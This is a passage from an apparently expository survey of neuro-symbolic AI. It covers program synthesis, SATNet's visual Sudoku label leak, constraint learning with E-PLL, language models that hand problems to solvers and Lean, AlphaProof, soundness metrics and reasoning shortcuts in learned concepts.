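Another response to the size of the search is to learn where to look. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, writes short programs instead of logical rules. Each task consists of a few examples, such as lists of numbers before and after some operation, and DreamCoder has to find a program that reproduces them. It starts with a small library of basic functions and alternates between three phases:

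- **Wake.** A neural network looks at the examples and estimates which library functions the program will need. A search then tries programs in order of estimated probability.
- **Abstraction sleep.** DreamCoder rewrites the programs it has found in equivalent forms and looks for parts they have in common. It adds a part to the library if this shortens the library and the programs taken together.
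- **Dream sleep.** DreamCoder builds random programs from the library and runs them to create new tasks with known solutions. The network trains on these and on tasks already solved.

The growing library shortens the search. Ignoring arguments, there are 20⁶ = 64 million possible six-call programs with a library of 20 functions. If the program being sought is the same three-call pattern used twice, and that pattern becomes the 21st function, the program needs only two calls, and there are 21² = 441 possible two-call programs.

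With a ten-minute limit, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of text-editing problems from a program-synthesis competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In another test, it recovered 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples after eight rounds of learning. These results depend on having many related tasks, since a pattern that occurs once is not worth adding to the library. The starting functions also influence what DreamCoder can find, much as a template does. Most of the tasks supplied numbers, lists or text directly, so DreamCoder did not have to learn the symbols.

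### SATNet and visual Sudoku

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) appeared to have solved the combined problem without templates. SATNet is a network layer that learns constraints from solved examples. It represents a Sudoku grid as 729 true-or-false statements, nine for each of the 81 cells, such as "this cell is a 4". Its weights form a matrix S with a row for each constraint and a column for each statement. In ordinary logic, each entry would be 1, −1 or 0, depending on whether the constraint contains the statement, its negation or neither. SATNet allows entries to be any number so that gradient descent can adjust them.

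To solve a puzzle, the layer replaces each statement i with an arrow vᵢ of length 1 and compares it with a fixed arrow t that stands for "true":

P(statement i is true) = arccos(−vᵢ · t) / π.

An arrow that points the same way as t has probability 1, and one at right angles to it has probability 0.5. The layer keeps the arrows for the given digits fixed and turns the others to minimise Σ cᵢⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ), where cᵢⱼ are the entries of SᵀS. A positive cᵢⱼ pushes two arrows apart and a negative one pulls them together. This minimisation is a smooth approximation of MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible.

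After training on 9,000 puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3% of new ones, while the better of two convolutional networks solved 15.1%. Wang and colleagues then scrambled the order of the 729 statements, which hides the layout of the grid. SATNet's score did not change, but neither convolutional network solved any puzzles.

In visual Sudoku, the given digits (the hints) are MNIST images. A digit reader passes its probabilities to the SATNet layer, and the two train together. This system solved 63.2% of test puzzles. Wang and colleagues compared that with 74.7%, the chance that a reader with 99.2% accuracy reads every hint correctly in a puzzle with 36.2 hints, the average.

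*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2020) found that the digit reader had been receiving labels. The training label was the whole solved grid, including the hint cells. SATNet passes its inputs through unchanged, so its output for a hint cell was the digit reader's prediction. If a cell showed a handwritten 7, the loss compared that prediction with the correct label, 7. The reader was therefore training as an ordinary digit classifier, without any help from the rules of Sudoku.

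The leak is easy to miss because it is harmless when the hints are symbols. The output for a hint cell is then already correct and adds nothing to the loss. When Chang and colleagues excluded the hint cells from the loss, the score on symbolic puzzles stayed at 97.6%, but the score on visual puzzles fell to zero and the digit classifier never did better than chance. Even with the leak, eight of ten training runs failed completely. In the two that worked, the share of solved puzzles began to rise only after the classifier had learned the digits.

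They also proposed a much easier test, the MNIST mapping problem. The system sees one digit and must output the symbol paired with it, where the pairing between the ten digits and ten symbols is fixed but unknown. A digit classifier and a table with ten entries would solve it, yet some SATNet configurations scored no better than chance. SATNet reached 99% with careful tuning; for example, the digit classifier had to learn more slowly than the SATNet layer. A plain network can pass by learning the output labels directly, so the test is useful only for checking a solver layer.

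In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) repaired the method. They removed the hint labels from the data, then sorted the digit images into nine groups by appearance alone. This put about 95% of the images in the right group but did not identify which digit each group represented. The rules of Sudoku cannot be used to identify the digits either, because the rules stay the same when digits are swapped. The system therefore learned which group was which digit from the labels for the cells the puzzle leaves blank, while it learned the rules. Topan, Rolnick and Si also traced the failed runs to a minor error in the code.

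| Version | Labels for the hints | Visual puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | Leaked | 63.2% |
| Ten new runs by Chang and colleagues | Leaked | 11.9% on average |
| The same with the leak closed | None | 0% |
| Corrected code of Topan and colleagues | Leaked | 66.5% |
| Grouping the images first | None | 64.8% |

The repair depends on the digits looking different enough to group. The later steps fail when grouping accuracy is below about 88%, and four of ten grouping runs fell below that level. Symbols that differ more in meaning than in appearance would be harder to group.

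In *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) checked what the layer had learned from symbolic puzzles. Rounding S to 1, −1 and 0 gave rules that solved no test puzzles. The numbers cᵢⱼ worked better, because each acts as a preference for two statements to have the same or different truth values. Li and colleagues converted these preferences into weighted logical rules and gave them to an exact solver. On 4-by-4 puzzles this raised accuracy from 99.89% to 100%, and they verified that the rules give the correct answer for every puzzle with a unique solution. The rules for 9-by-9 puzzles had hundreds of thousands of clauses, too many to verify. But whenever SATNet gave a wrong answer, the correct answer scored higher under the learned rules, so the mistakes came from SATNet's approximate solving.

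The 63.2% correctly measured the share of puzzles solved, but it did not measure learning without digit labels. Designers of similar benchmarks should remove the input labels from the data, as Topan and colleagues did, because a leak through the loss is hard to spot in code. They should also ask for the digit reader's accuracy, the result of every training run and the score with an exact solver in place of the learned one. If a benchmark allows digit labels, it needs a baseline that trains the digit reader on them directly, which Chang and colleagues point out is better than leaking them through the loss.

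### Learning constraints without solving puzzles

An exact solver makes better predictions than SATNet's approximation, but using one during training is slow. Early in training the learned constraints are almost random, and random problems can be extremely hard to solve. Defresne, Barbe and Schiex (2023), in *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning*, therefore train without a solver and use an exact one only for prediction.

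Their network gives a cost to every pair of values in every pair of cells. The cost of "4 here and 4 there" should be high if the two cells share a row and zero if they are unrelated. The solver then looks for the grid with the lowest total cost. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the correct grid, but that requires a sum over all 9⁸¹ ways to fill it. The pseudo-likelihood, which the statistician Julian Besag proposed in 1975, replaces this with one small calculation per cell:

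loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | all the other cells),

where yᵢ is the correct digit in cell i. Each term compares only nine digits. The probability of a digit is proportional to e^(−cost), where the cost is the sum of its pairwise costs with the digits in the other cells.

On Sudoku this fails completely. If the other 80 cells are known, the row alone determines the missing digit. Once the network has learned the row constraints, the loss is close to zero, so it does not learn the column or 3-by-3 block constraints. A real puzzle has many empty cells, and the row constraints are not enough to solve it.

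The remedy is to ignore some randomly chosen cells in each calculation. Defresne and colleagues call this method the E-PLL, after Emmental cheese, which has holes. If the calculation ignores ten of the other 80 cells, it leaves out at least one of the eight others in the row about two times in three. The row alone then no longer determines the digit, so the network has to use the columns and blocks as well.

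*Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with others on symbolic Sudoku. Puzzles with fewer hints are generally harder, and a puzzle needs at least 17 hints to have a unique solution.

| System | Training puzzles | Average hints in test | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent relational network | 180,000 | 17 | 96.6% |
| Recurrent transformer | 180,000 | 17 | 96.7% |
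| SATNet | 9,000 | 36.2 | 95.1–99.8% |
| SATNet | 9,000 | 17 | 86.1–86.2% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 1,000, each with 1,000 variants | 24.8 | 55% |
| E-PLL with exact solver | 100 | 17 | 100% |
| E-PLL with exact solver | 10, each with 99 variants | 24.8 | 100% |

SATNet's two rows show how much a score can depend on the choice of test puzzles. The E-PLL system trained in about four minutes and succeeded from all ten random starting points. It recovered the 810 pairwise constraints of Sudoku and no others, so its accuracy should extend to every valid puzzle.

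Defresne and colleagues attribute the small amount of data needed to how little the network has to learn. A full set of pairwise costs has 262,440 entries, most of them zero, whereas a direct mapping would need an answer for every possible puzzle. The purely neural systems in the table also have to learn how to search, which the E-PLL system leaves to a solver that experts have refined for years. It also helps that E-PLL considers only constraints between pairs of cells, the only kind in Sudoku. A constraint-learning program with no neural network also reached 100% on symbolic Sudoku, from 200 puzzles.

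Visual Sudoku is the better test of the combination. Defresne and colleagues withheld the labels for the hints and let the solver fill them in from the labelled cells and the current constraints. This brings the solver back into training, so they started with puzzles with only 17 hints. The system solved 92.1% to 93.4% of test puzzles, about as many as the best competitor. Without the solver's corrections, it would have solved only 69.3% to 72.9%. When a misread digit breaks the rules, the solver can often work out the right one, so a high score on solved puzzles can hide a weaker digit reader.

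The task is still easier than learning symbols and rules from images alone. Each training puzzle has 17 to 34 hints, so at least 47 cells are labeled with the correct digit. The network can learn most of the rules from these labels and then use the rules to work out what the images show.

### From Sudoku to proteins

The same method applies to protein design, where nobody can write down the complete rules. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the designer looks for a chain that will fold into a desired shape. Each position is like a Sudoku cell with 20 possible values instead of nine, and a chain can have hundreds of positions. From the shape around each pair of positions, the network predicts a 20-by-20 table of penalties for the possible amino acid pairs. A solver then picks a chain with a low total penalty, using an approximate method for long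 chains.

Defresne and colleagues trained their system on 17,000 known proteins and measured how often the designed chain had the same amino acid as the natural one. The median on the test proteins was 48.4% with the E-PLL and 45.1% with the ordinary pseudo-likelihood. The ordinary version does much better on proteins than on Sudoku, probably because few combinations are strictly impossible. On a separate set of small proteins, the E-PLL system matched 33.0% of amino acids, compared with a published 17.9% for Rosetta, a widely used design program based on physical energies.

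A perfect score is unattainable because many different chains fold into the same shape. Biologists usually expect two proteins to share a shape if more than 30% of their amino acids match. The measure therefore penalises good designs that differ from the natural protein. It also does not test whether a designed chain folds as intended.

Because the output is a set of explicit costs, an engineer can add requirements after training, such as a limit on the protein's electric charge or on the number of different amino acids. Marra and colleagues note that meeting several such requirements at once can be difficult with purely neural sampling. They also report that training with pseudo-likelihoods now works on examples with several thousand interacting amino acids.

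## Language models that use solvers and proof checkers

DreamCoder, SATNet and the E-PLL system learn rules from solved examples. But people have already written many rules down in laws, manuals and puzzle books. A large language model can translate such text into a formal language, and a solver or proof checker then does the reasoning. Engineers don't have to write the background knowledge by hand, but a mistranslated rule can lead to a wrong answer even when every later step is correct.

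### From a puzzle to a program

In a short example puzzle, Ana, Ben and Cleo each give one talk, in slots 1 to 3. Ana speaks right before Ben, and Cleo does not speak last. The task is to find the order of the talks.

1. The language model translates the puzzle into constraints on three variables, each with the value 1, 2 or 3:

```
Different(ana, ben, cleo)
ben == ana + 1
cleo != 3
```

2. A program passes the constraints to Z3, a widely used solver. Z3 has no function called `Different`, so the run stops with an error message.
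3. The program sends the message back to the model, which changes `Different` to `Distinct`, the correct name.
4. Z3 looks for values that satisfy all three lines. If Ana has slot 1 and Ben slot 2, only slot 3 is left for Cleo, which the last line forbids. If Ana has slot 2 and Ben slot 3, Cleo gets slot 1.
5. The model reports the order: Cleo, Ana, Ben.

Suppose the model had written `ben > ana` for the second line. The code runs without an error, but it only requires Ana to speak some time before Ben. Two orders satisfy it, and Z3 may return Ana, Cleo, Ben, which is wrong although the solver made no mistake. Z3 may also return the correct order, and a benchmark that scores only answers would then count a bad translation as a success.

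Such errors also occur with fixed conversion rules. In *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) convert logical formulas into the language of NARS, a reasoning system. Their converter turns "A implies B or C" into "A implies B" and "A implies C", so "every guest drinks tea or coffee" would become "every guest drinks both". They acknowledge that this strengthens the original. Their benchmark keeps only problems for which the reasoner gives the known answer, but a matching answer does not prove that the conversion preserved the meaning.

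Two systems from 2023 established the procedure. According to *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), Logic-LM translated problems into symbolic programs, ran a solver and used self-refinement to improve the translation. LINC translated premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, then used a theorem prover to determine whether the conclusion was true.

### Checking the meaning of a translation

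Error messages identify code that cannot run, but they don't catch code that runs and misstates the problem. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) therefore follows earlier work in reporting both the share of programs that run and the share of those that give the correct answer. If 80% run and 90% of those are correct, the overall score is 72%. Better error messages could fix only the programs that don't run.

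One way to check a formula's meaning is to have a model translate it back into ordinary language, and then have a person or another model compare the result with the original. In the puzzle, `ben > ana` would come back as "Ben speaks after Ana", and the person or model comparing the two would have to detect that "right" is missing.

A solver can compare two translations more strictly. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes the usual test, in which the solver searches for a case where exactly one of the formulas φ and ψ is true, written ¬(φ ↔ ψ). For `ben == ana + 1` and `ben > ana`, the solver would find Ana in slot 1 and Ben in slot 3. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent. But this test needs a second translation, and two translations that share a misreading will pass.

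The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) concludes that checking syntax helps models of every kind, while checking meaning remains an open problem. Solvers give rigorous but partial feedback, such as detecting that a set of rules contradicts itself, whereas language models can judge the whole meaning but without guarantees. For the mathematics benchmark *MathAdv* (2026), a second model and a human expert compared each translation with its source, and then another expert reviewed it.

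Some designs make translation errors less harmful. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) uses formal translations only to show a model where its reasoning about a program may be wrong. A mistranslation can cause wasted work, but it cannot make the system accept a false result.

### Does the solver help?

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares the same models with and without a solver. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It reasoned in words when it had no solver, and wrote Python code that called a solver library when it had one. In the last column, it was also given an example of a good translation.

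| Task | Model alone | With solver | With solver and example |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic with a hidden number | 90.3 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| School arithmetic with large numbers | 69.1 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| Zebra puzzles, easy | 77.9 | 69.7 | 96.4 |
| Zebra puzzles, hard | 8.9 | 26.5 | 62.1 |

In a zebra puzzle, the player uses clues to work out each house's colour, owner, pet and other features. Six houses with six features allow about 10¹⁷ arrangements, so a solver's ability to search and backtrack is valuable. On the hard puzzles, adding an example of a good translation raised the score by more than adding the solver alone had, so translation was a large part of the difficulty.

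The solver lowered accuracy on problems that depended on unstated knowledge. On EntailmentBank, where the task is to derive a conclusion from given facts, GPT-4o scored 81.8% alone and 27.4% when it wrote programs in the logic language Prolog. On ordinary school arithmetic, the solver raised the score of a small model, CodeLlama-13B, from 22.1% to 38.9%, but GPT-4o did better alone.

He and Wang also varied the number of attempts. When GPT-4o wrote Prolog for the large-number problems without an example, its accuracy was 49% with one attempt, 63% with two and 71% with ten. It solved 84% of the zebra puzzles when it used Python and had an example, however many attempts it had. Repeated attempts mainly help a model that makes syntax errors.

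Newer models complicate the comparison because they write long reasoning traces before they answer. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) told three such models to translate problems and leave the solving to a program. They examined 2,000 attempts at scheduling tasks, zebra puzzles and block-stacking problems. In 85% of the traces, the model worked on the solution anyway, and this used 24% of all reasoning tokens.

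The models were often good at it. Among traces with a complete answer that the researchers could check, the answer was wrong in 2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 11% for Qwen3.8-27B and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures exclude traces that never reached a complete answer, so they somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. Still, a solver can now improve accuracy on such tasks by much less than it could with GPT-4o.

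Most programs calculated the answer from scratch, but 163 of the 1,791 that ran took some or all of it from the trace. Of these, 47 only printed an answer the model had already worked out, which gives no more assurance than the model's own reasoning. When the answer in the trace was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, while 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently were correct. Another 37 of those 84 gave the same wrong answer as the trace, perhaps because the model had misread the problem before writing either the trace or the program.

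Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders, and giving the real values only to the finished program, reduced it by 97% without lowering accuracy. A benchmark designer who wants to test translation should do the same, because the program then has to compute the answer.

Models show a related failure in legal reasoning. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that they declared that a conclusion followed from a text, or contradicted it, when running the solver showed neither, and that translations introduced false assumptions. Even the best model at writing solver code, a version of Claude, made errors in about 25.5% of cases.

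### Writing rules for a neural-symbolic predictor

A language model can also write the background knowledge for the systems in earlier sections. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tested this from the text of a rule to the final prediction:

1. The language model receives a description of the rule and a list of variables with their meanings.
2. It writes the rule in one of five formats, including Python libraries and DIMACS, a bare list of numbers that solvers read.
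3. If the syntax is wrong, the model receives the error message and tries again.
4. A program converts the result into a standard propositional formula and compiles it into a circuit.
5. A semantic probabilistic layer uses the circuit to give every forbidden combination of outputs a probability of zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

Suppose the network gives red light (R) a probability of 0.9, pedestrian (P) 0.2 and stop (S) 0.3. The four combinations permitted by the traffic rule S ⇔ (R ∨ P) have a total probability of 0.332. Those with "stop" account for 0.276, so after rescaling "stop" has a probability of 0.276 / 0.332 = 0.83.

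The paper's own example shows how easily a formula can differ from its description in words. The text says that the car "can move forward" when the light is green and the road is clear, but the formula, (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward, requires the car to move forward then. The formula also permits driving through a red light.

Bortolotti and colleagues score a translation by counting how many truth assignments it shares with an expert's formula. Suppose a model translates the traffic rule as (R ∨ P) ⇒ S, which omits the requirement that the car not stop without a reason. Its formula allows the expert's four assignments and one more, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/4, and F1, which combines the two, is 0.89. Low recall would be a more serious fault than low precision, because the layer makes it impossible to predict any combination that the formula wrongly excludes.

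Their benchmark has 18 tasks, including MNIST addition, Sudoku, ROAD-R and the Warcraft maps. Average results for some of the models, with detailed descriptions of the rules, were:

| Language model | F1 | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.786 | 7.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.706 | 3.9% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.569 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.372 | 30.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.040 | 55.6% |

All of these are open-weight models, so the results do not show what the strongest commercial models can do. Less detailed descriptions lowered the average F1 from 0.455 to 0.330. A very simple format like DIMACS makes it easy to write something valid, but not to write the right rule. DIMACS had the fewest syntax errors, but its F1 was only 0.364, compared with 0.575 for CPMpy, a Python library.

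Bortolotti and colleagues then trained predictors with rules from three of the models, using the best format and prompt. GPT-OSS-120B produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 were equivalent to the expert's. Olmo 3 failed on six tasks and Qwen3-8B on seven, either because the model produced no formula or a useless one (for example, one that nothing could satisfy), or because the run crashed. Both smaller models failed on ROAD-R, which has 243 constraints.

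When a formula was usable, the predictor's F1 was on average within 0.03 of the result with the expert's formula. That average excludes the unusable formulas, so it is a poor measure of how reliable the smaller models are. Small differences are also hard to interpret. On one task, F1 fell by 0.09 even though the two formulas were equivalent. It fell by the same amount on ROAD-R, where they were not equivalent.

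Rules that permitted too many combinations lowered F1 only slightly. GPT-OSS-120B's rule for the Warcraft maps permitted 1.75 times as many combinations as the expert's, yet F1 fell by only 0.03, probably because the network learned from the data to avoid the extra ones. It may not avoid them when the test data differ from the training data. F1 fell further, from 0.81 to 0.70, when Qwen3-8B's rule for a visual puzzle permitted only 2% of the valid combinations.

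The benchmark supplies the list of variables, so it does not test whether a language model can decide which concepts a task needs. That decision may be the harder part in an unfamiliar application.

### AlphaProof: learning from a proof checker

A solver searches for an answer, while a proof checker only verifies the steps it is given. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to produce those steps. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its training in Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. AlphaProof's design follows AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself.

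A proof in Lean resembles a one-player game in which the position is the list of statements still to prove and each move is a proof step. Suppose the goal is to show that the sum of two even numbers is even. One step is to write the numbers as m + m and n + n. The goal is then to find a number k such that the sum equals k + k. Choosing k = m leaves a statement that can't be proved, while k = m + n leaves arithmetic that Lean can verify. A neural network proposes promising steps, a search algorithm tries them, and Lean rejects invalid ones. The network then trains on the successful proofs so that it proposes better steps.

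This requires many problems. According to a summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, a language model turned about one million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslated problem is still usable for training, because Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, not the original text. Particle News reports that for difficult problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on those before returning to the original problem.

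At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. Together with the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2, it solved four of the six problems, a result Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal. *Nature* published the account more than a year later, in November 2025.

### What a checked proof guarantees

Much harder results followed in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical articles. Its models worked on each result for an average of three hours, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% of the articles came with Lean code. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists Fermat's Last Theorem and a result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow among the theorems with formal proofs.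 Naru News' *What is a formal proof?* reports that in November Lean checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians had found with an AI. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with access to a leading AI model can now check their own papers.

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the classic definition of a formal proof as a sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A, then B". Lean uses a richer logic but applies the same principle and checks every step. If it accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, even if an unreliable language model wrote the proof.

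The guarantee holds only if the code contains no "sorry", the Lean keyword that marks a gap, and no extra axioms that assume what it should prove. The proof also must not exploit a bug in Lean itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, mentions a recent bug of this kind and recommends further tests for code written by AI. When the post appeared in November, nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's collection.

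The formal theorem must also match its title. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A theorem with a minus sign can therefore be correct in Lean but not mean what a mathematician would expect. Somebody has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof.

A written proof can also be wrong even when a proof checker has accepted the formal version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that they do not correspond. The formal theorem is still proved, but readers cannot rely on Lean to confirm the written argument. The paper also shows that, in general, translating mathematical text faithfully is harder than any problem a computer can solve. No method can therefore work for every text, though a correct translation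 of a particular paper may still be possible.

### Is built-in logic still needed?

Researchers disagree about what these systems mean for neural-symbolic AI. A working group at the November 2025 Dagstuhl seminar counted language models with tools and verifiers, along with AlphaGeometry, among the field's successes (Thanapalasingam and colleagues). Marra and colleagues add that solvers and proof checkers already help train the leading models and extend what they can do. The best argument for this view is that neither part could produce a guaranteed proof alone, since the network proposes the proof and the checker verifies it. Whether that makes the whole system neural-symbolic depends on how the field is defined, which is disputed.

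Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) argue in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* that benchmark scores can never establish that a model reasons soundly, because it may solve a problem today and fail tomorrow on the same problem with the names changed. They want formal guarantees of correctness, and they prefer to control the network's design or its loss. But they allow the formal reasoning to take place inside or outside the network, so a proof checker could meet part of their demand.

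Their own example of built-in logic is the Logical Boltzmann Machine, a network that gives each combination of truth values a number called its energy. They derive the network's connections from a logical formula and prove that the combinations with the lowest energy are exactly those that satisfy it. An engineer could add such a module to a larger network to impose a safety rule. On six hard optimisation problems with 1,260 clauses each, the Logical Boltzmann Machine satisfied 1,079 clauses on average. Loandra, a conventional solver, satisfied 1,089 and did better on five of the six.

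Building rules into a network also doesn't guarantee that the network will follow them. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) concede that further training may erase rules written directly into the weights, and that rules in the loss only encourage compliance.

A third view is that general models learn to reason without any logic in their design. D'Avila Garcez and Odense cite a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that networks have progressed most when they were free to learn without expert knowledge. Amonkar and colleagues' findings support this view, since the models solved most of the puzzles in ordinary text before any solver ran. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent with human guidance wrote a solver from scratch for one branch of logic, and it handled nearly as many test problems as Z3.

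The 2026 results count against the claim that a network needs built-in logic to find difficult proofs. In 2025 Tran and colleagues described leading models as stubbornly poor at formal reasoning. That description is out of date, but their point about guarantees still holds. OpenAI's authors have retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Three cases are too few to measure how much checking helps, but Lean is designed to catch this kind of mistake.

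The same results only partly support the first view. They show that an external checker makes a model's output far more trustworthy, but they do not show how much the checker helps the model find the proof. To measure that, researchers would have to train and run the same model with and without the checker, on the same problems and with the same amount of computation.

### Counting nines

If guarantees are the main benefit, a benchmark should measure them. At the November seminar, Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services proposed expressing soundness in "nines", as cloud companies do for reliability. Five nines means 99.999%, or at most one unsound result in 100,000.

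Small benchmarks cannot establish that a system's certified answers are 99.999% accurate. If a system certifies 1,000 answers and all are correct, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Establishing 99.999% accuracy would require about 300,000 certified answers without an error. Tests of that size are possible with generated problems that have known answers, but not with hand-made collections.

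Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, because a system that always answers "unknown" never certifies anything false. Cook therefore mentions a second measure, Valid@N, which tracks whether a system reliably returns valid proofs rather than "unknown" or "invalid". The summary of his talk does not include a formula. The name resembles pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of N attempts.

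Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones. The first certifies 400 of the true claims and none of the false ones. The second certifies 950 true claims and two false ones, so 99.8% of its certificates are correct. The first is better for approving changes to a bank's security rules, and the second is better for suggesting proofs to a mathematician who will check them. A single accuracy score would rank the second system higher for both jobs.

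The number of nines also depends on where the measurement starts. Solvers and proof checkers rarely make mistakes, so almost any system in this section would score many nines if measured from the formula to the answer. Most errors arise earlier, when a model turns text into a formula. Amazon's approach includes translating the same text more than once and using a solver to test whether the translations are equivalent. If each of two translations is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent if the same model makes both translations, so a benchmark should start from the original text and count every certified answer that does not fit it.

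## Checking that learned symbols mean what they should

A mistranslated rule usually causes wrong answers eventually, but a misread image may not, because different concepts can lead to the same answer. A system can therefore get every test question right with symbols that do not mean what their names suggest. Users may notice the mismatch only when they reuse those symbols for another purpose.

### Pedestrians read as red lights

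The traffic rule S ⇔ (R ∨ P) makes a car stop for both red lights and pedestrians, so a concept extractor can swap the two without causing a wrong answer. If the same extractor is used in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians, the ambulance could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and fail to stop.

| On the road | Extractor reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
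|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop (correct) | Stop (wrong) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Both | Stop (correct) | Stop (correct) |

More training images under the ordinary rule would not expose the swap. In an emergency, the ambulance waits at a red light with nobody on the road and drives on when a pedestrian is in front of it.

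Marconato and colleagues use this example in their overview and describe further consequences. If the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will refer to a red light. If an engineer formally verifies that the car always stops for pedestrians, the proof applies to whatever the extractor labels a pedestrian. But they point out that the mix-up does no harm where only the answer matters, as in the ordinary car.

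For a precise definition, let g be the true concepts in an image, c the concepts the extractor reports, and β(c) the answer that the background knowledge gives for c. If the extractor always reports the same thing for the same true concepts, a function α describes its behaviour: c = α(g). The system has a reasoning shortcut when

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for some g.

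In the example, α swaps R and P. An extractor can also be undecided and divide its probability among several such functions.

### Counting shortcuts by hand

For small tasks, a designer can work out how many shortcuts exist before training anything. For example, the XOR of two handwritten bits is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same. A reader that processes one image at a time can read both kinds of bit correctly, swap them, call everything 0 or call everything 1. The last two always give an XOR of 0, which is wrong when the bits differ. Swapping always gives the right XOR, because flipping both bits does not change whether they differ. The task therefore has one shortcut, which gets a perfect score while reading every bit wrong.

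A reader that sees both images at once has more freedom, because it can treat each pair separately. It can read 00 and 11 each as either 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each as either 01 or 10. That makes 2⁴ = 16 readers with perfect scores, 15 of which misread at least one pair.

If M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, such a reader can interpret them in Mᴹ ways without changing any answer. Three combinations of R and P lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", so the traffic rule has 3³ × 1¹ = 27 perfect readers, 26 of which are shortcuts.

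A system is less likely to learn the wrong meanings for its symbols from MNIST addition than from XOR if it reads one image at a time and the training data include every pair of digits. A pair of images of the digit d has the label 2d, so a system that gives both images the same value gets the sum right only if that value is d. This argument fails for XOR because 00 and 11 have the same label.

Leaving out some pairs brings the shortcuts back. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, analyse MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4 and only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Let r(d) be the value that the reader gives to the digit d. The labels require

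r(0) + r(0) = 0, r(0) + r(1) = 1, r(2) + r(3) = 5, r(2) + r(4) = 6.

The first two equations fix r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The other two leave r(2) open, since r(3) = 5 − r(2) and r(4) = 6 − r(2). All values must lie between 0 and 4, so r(2) can be 2, 3 or 4:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Answer to 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Shortcut with r(2) = 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
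| Shortcut with r(2) = 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three get every training sum right, but only the correct one can add 3 and 4. If the reader can also output 5 to 9, as an ordinary MNIST reader can, three more readings fit the training sums.

Both shortcuts in the table give two digits the same value, so requiring a different value for each digit would exclude them. Adding training examples is another remedy. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests seven models with 0 + 2 added to the data, and then with 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 as well. In theory, 0 + 2 is enough, because it forces r(2) = 2 and the other equations then determine the values of 3 and 4. Any benefit from the other two sums would have to come from easier training.

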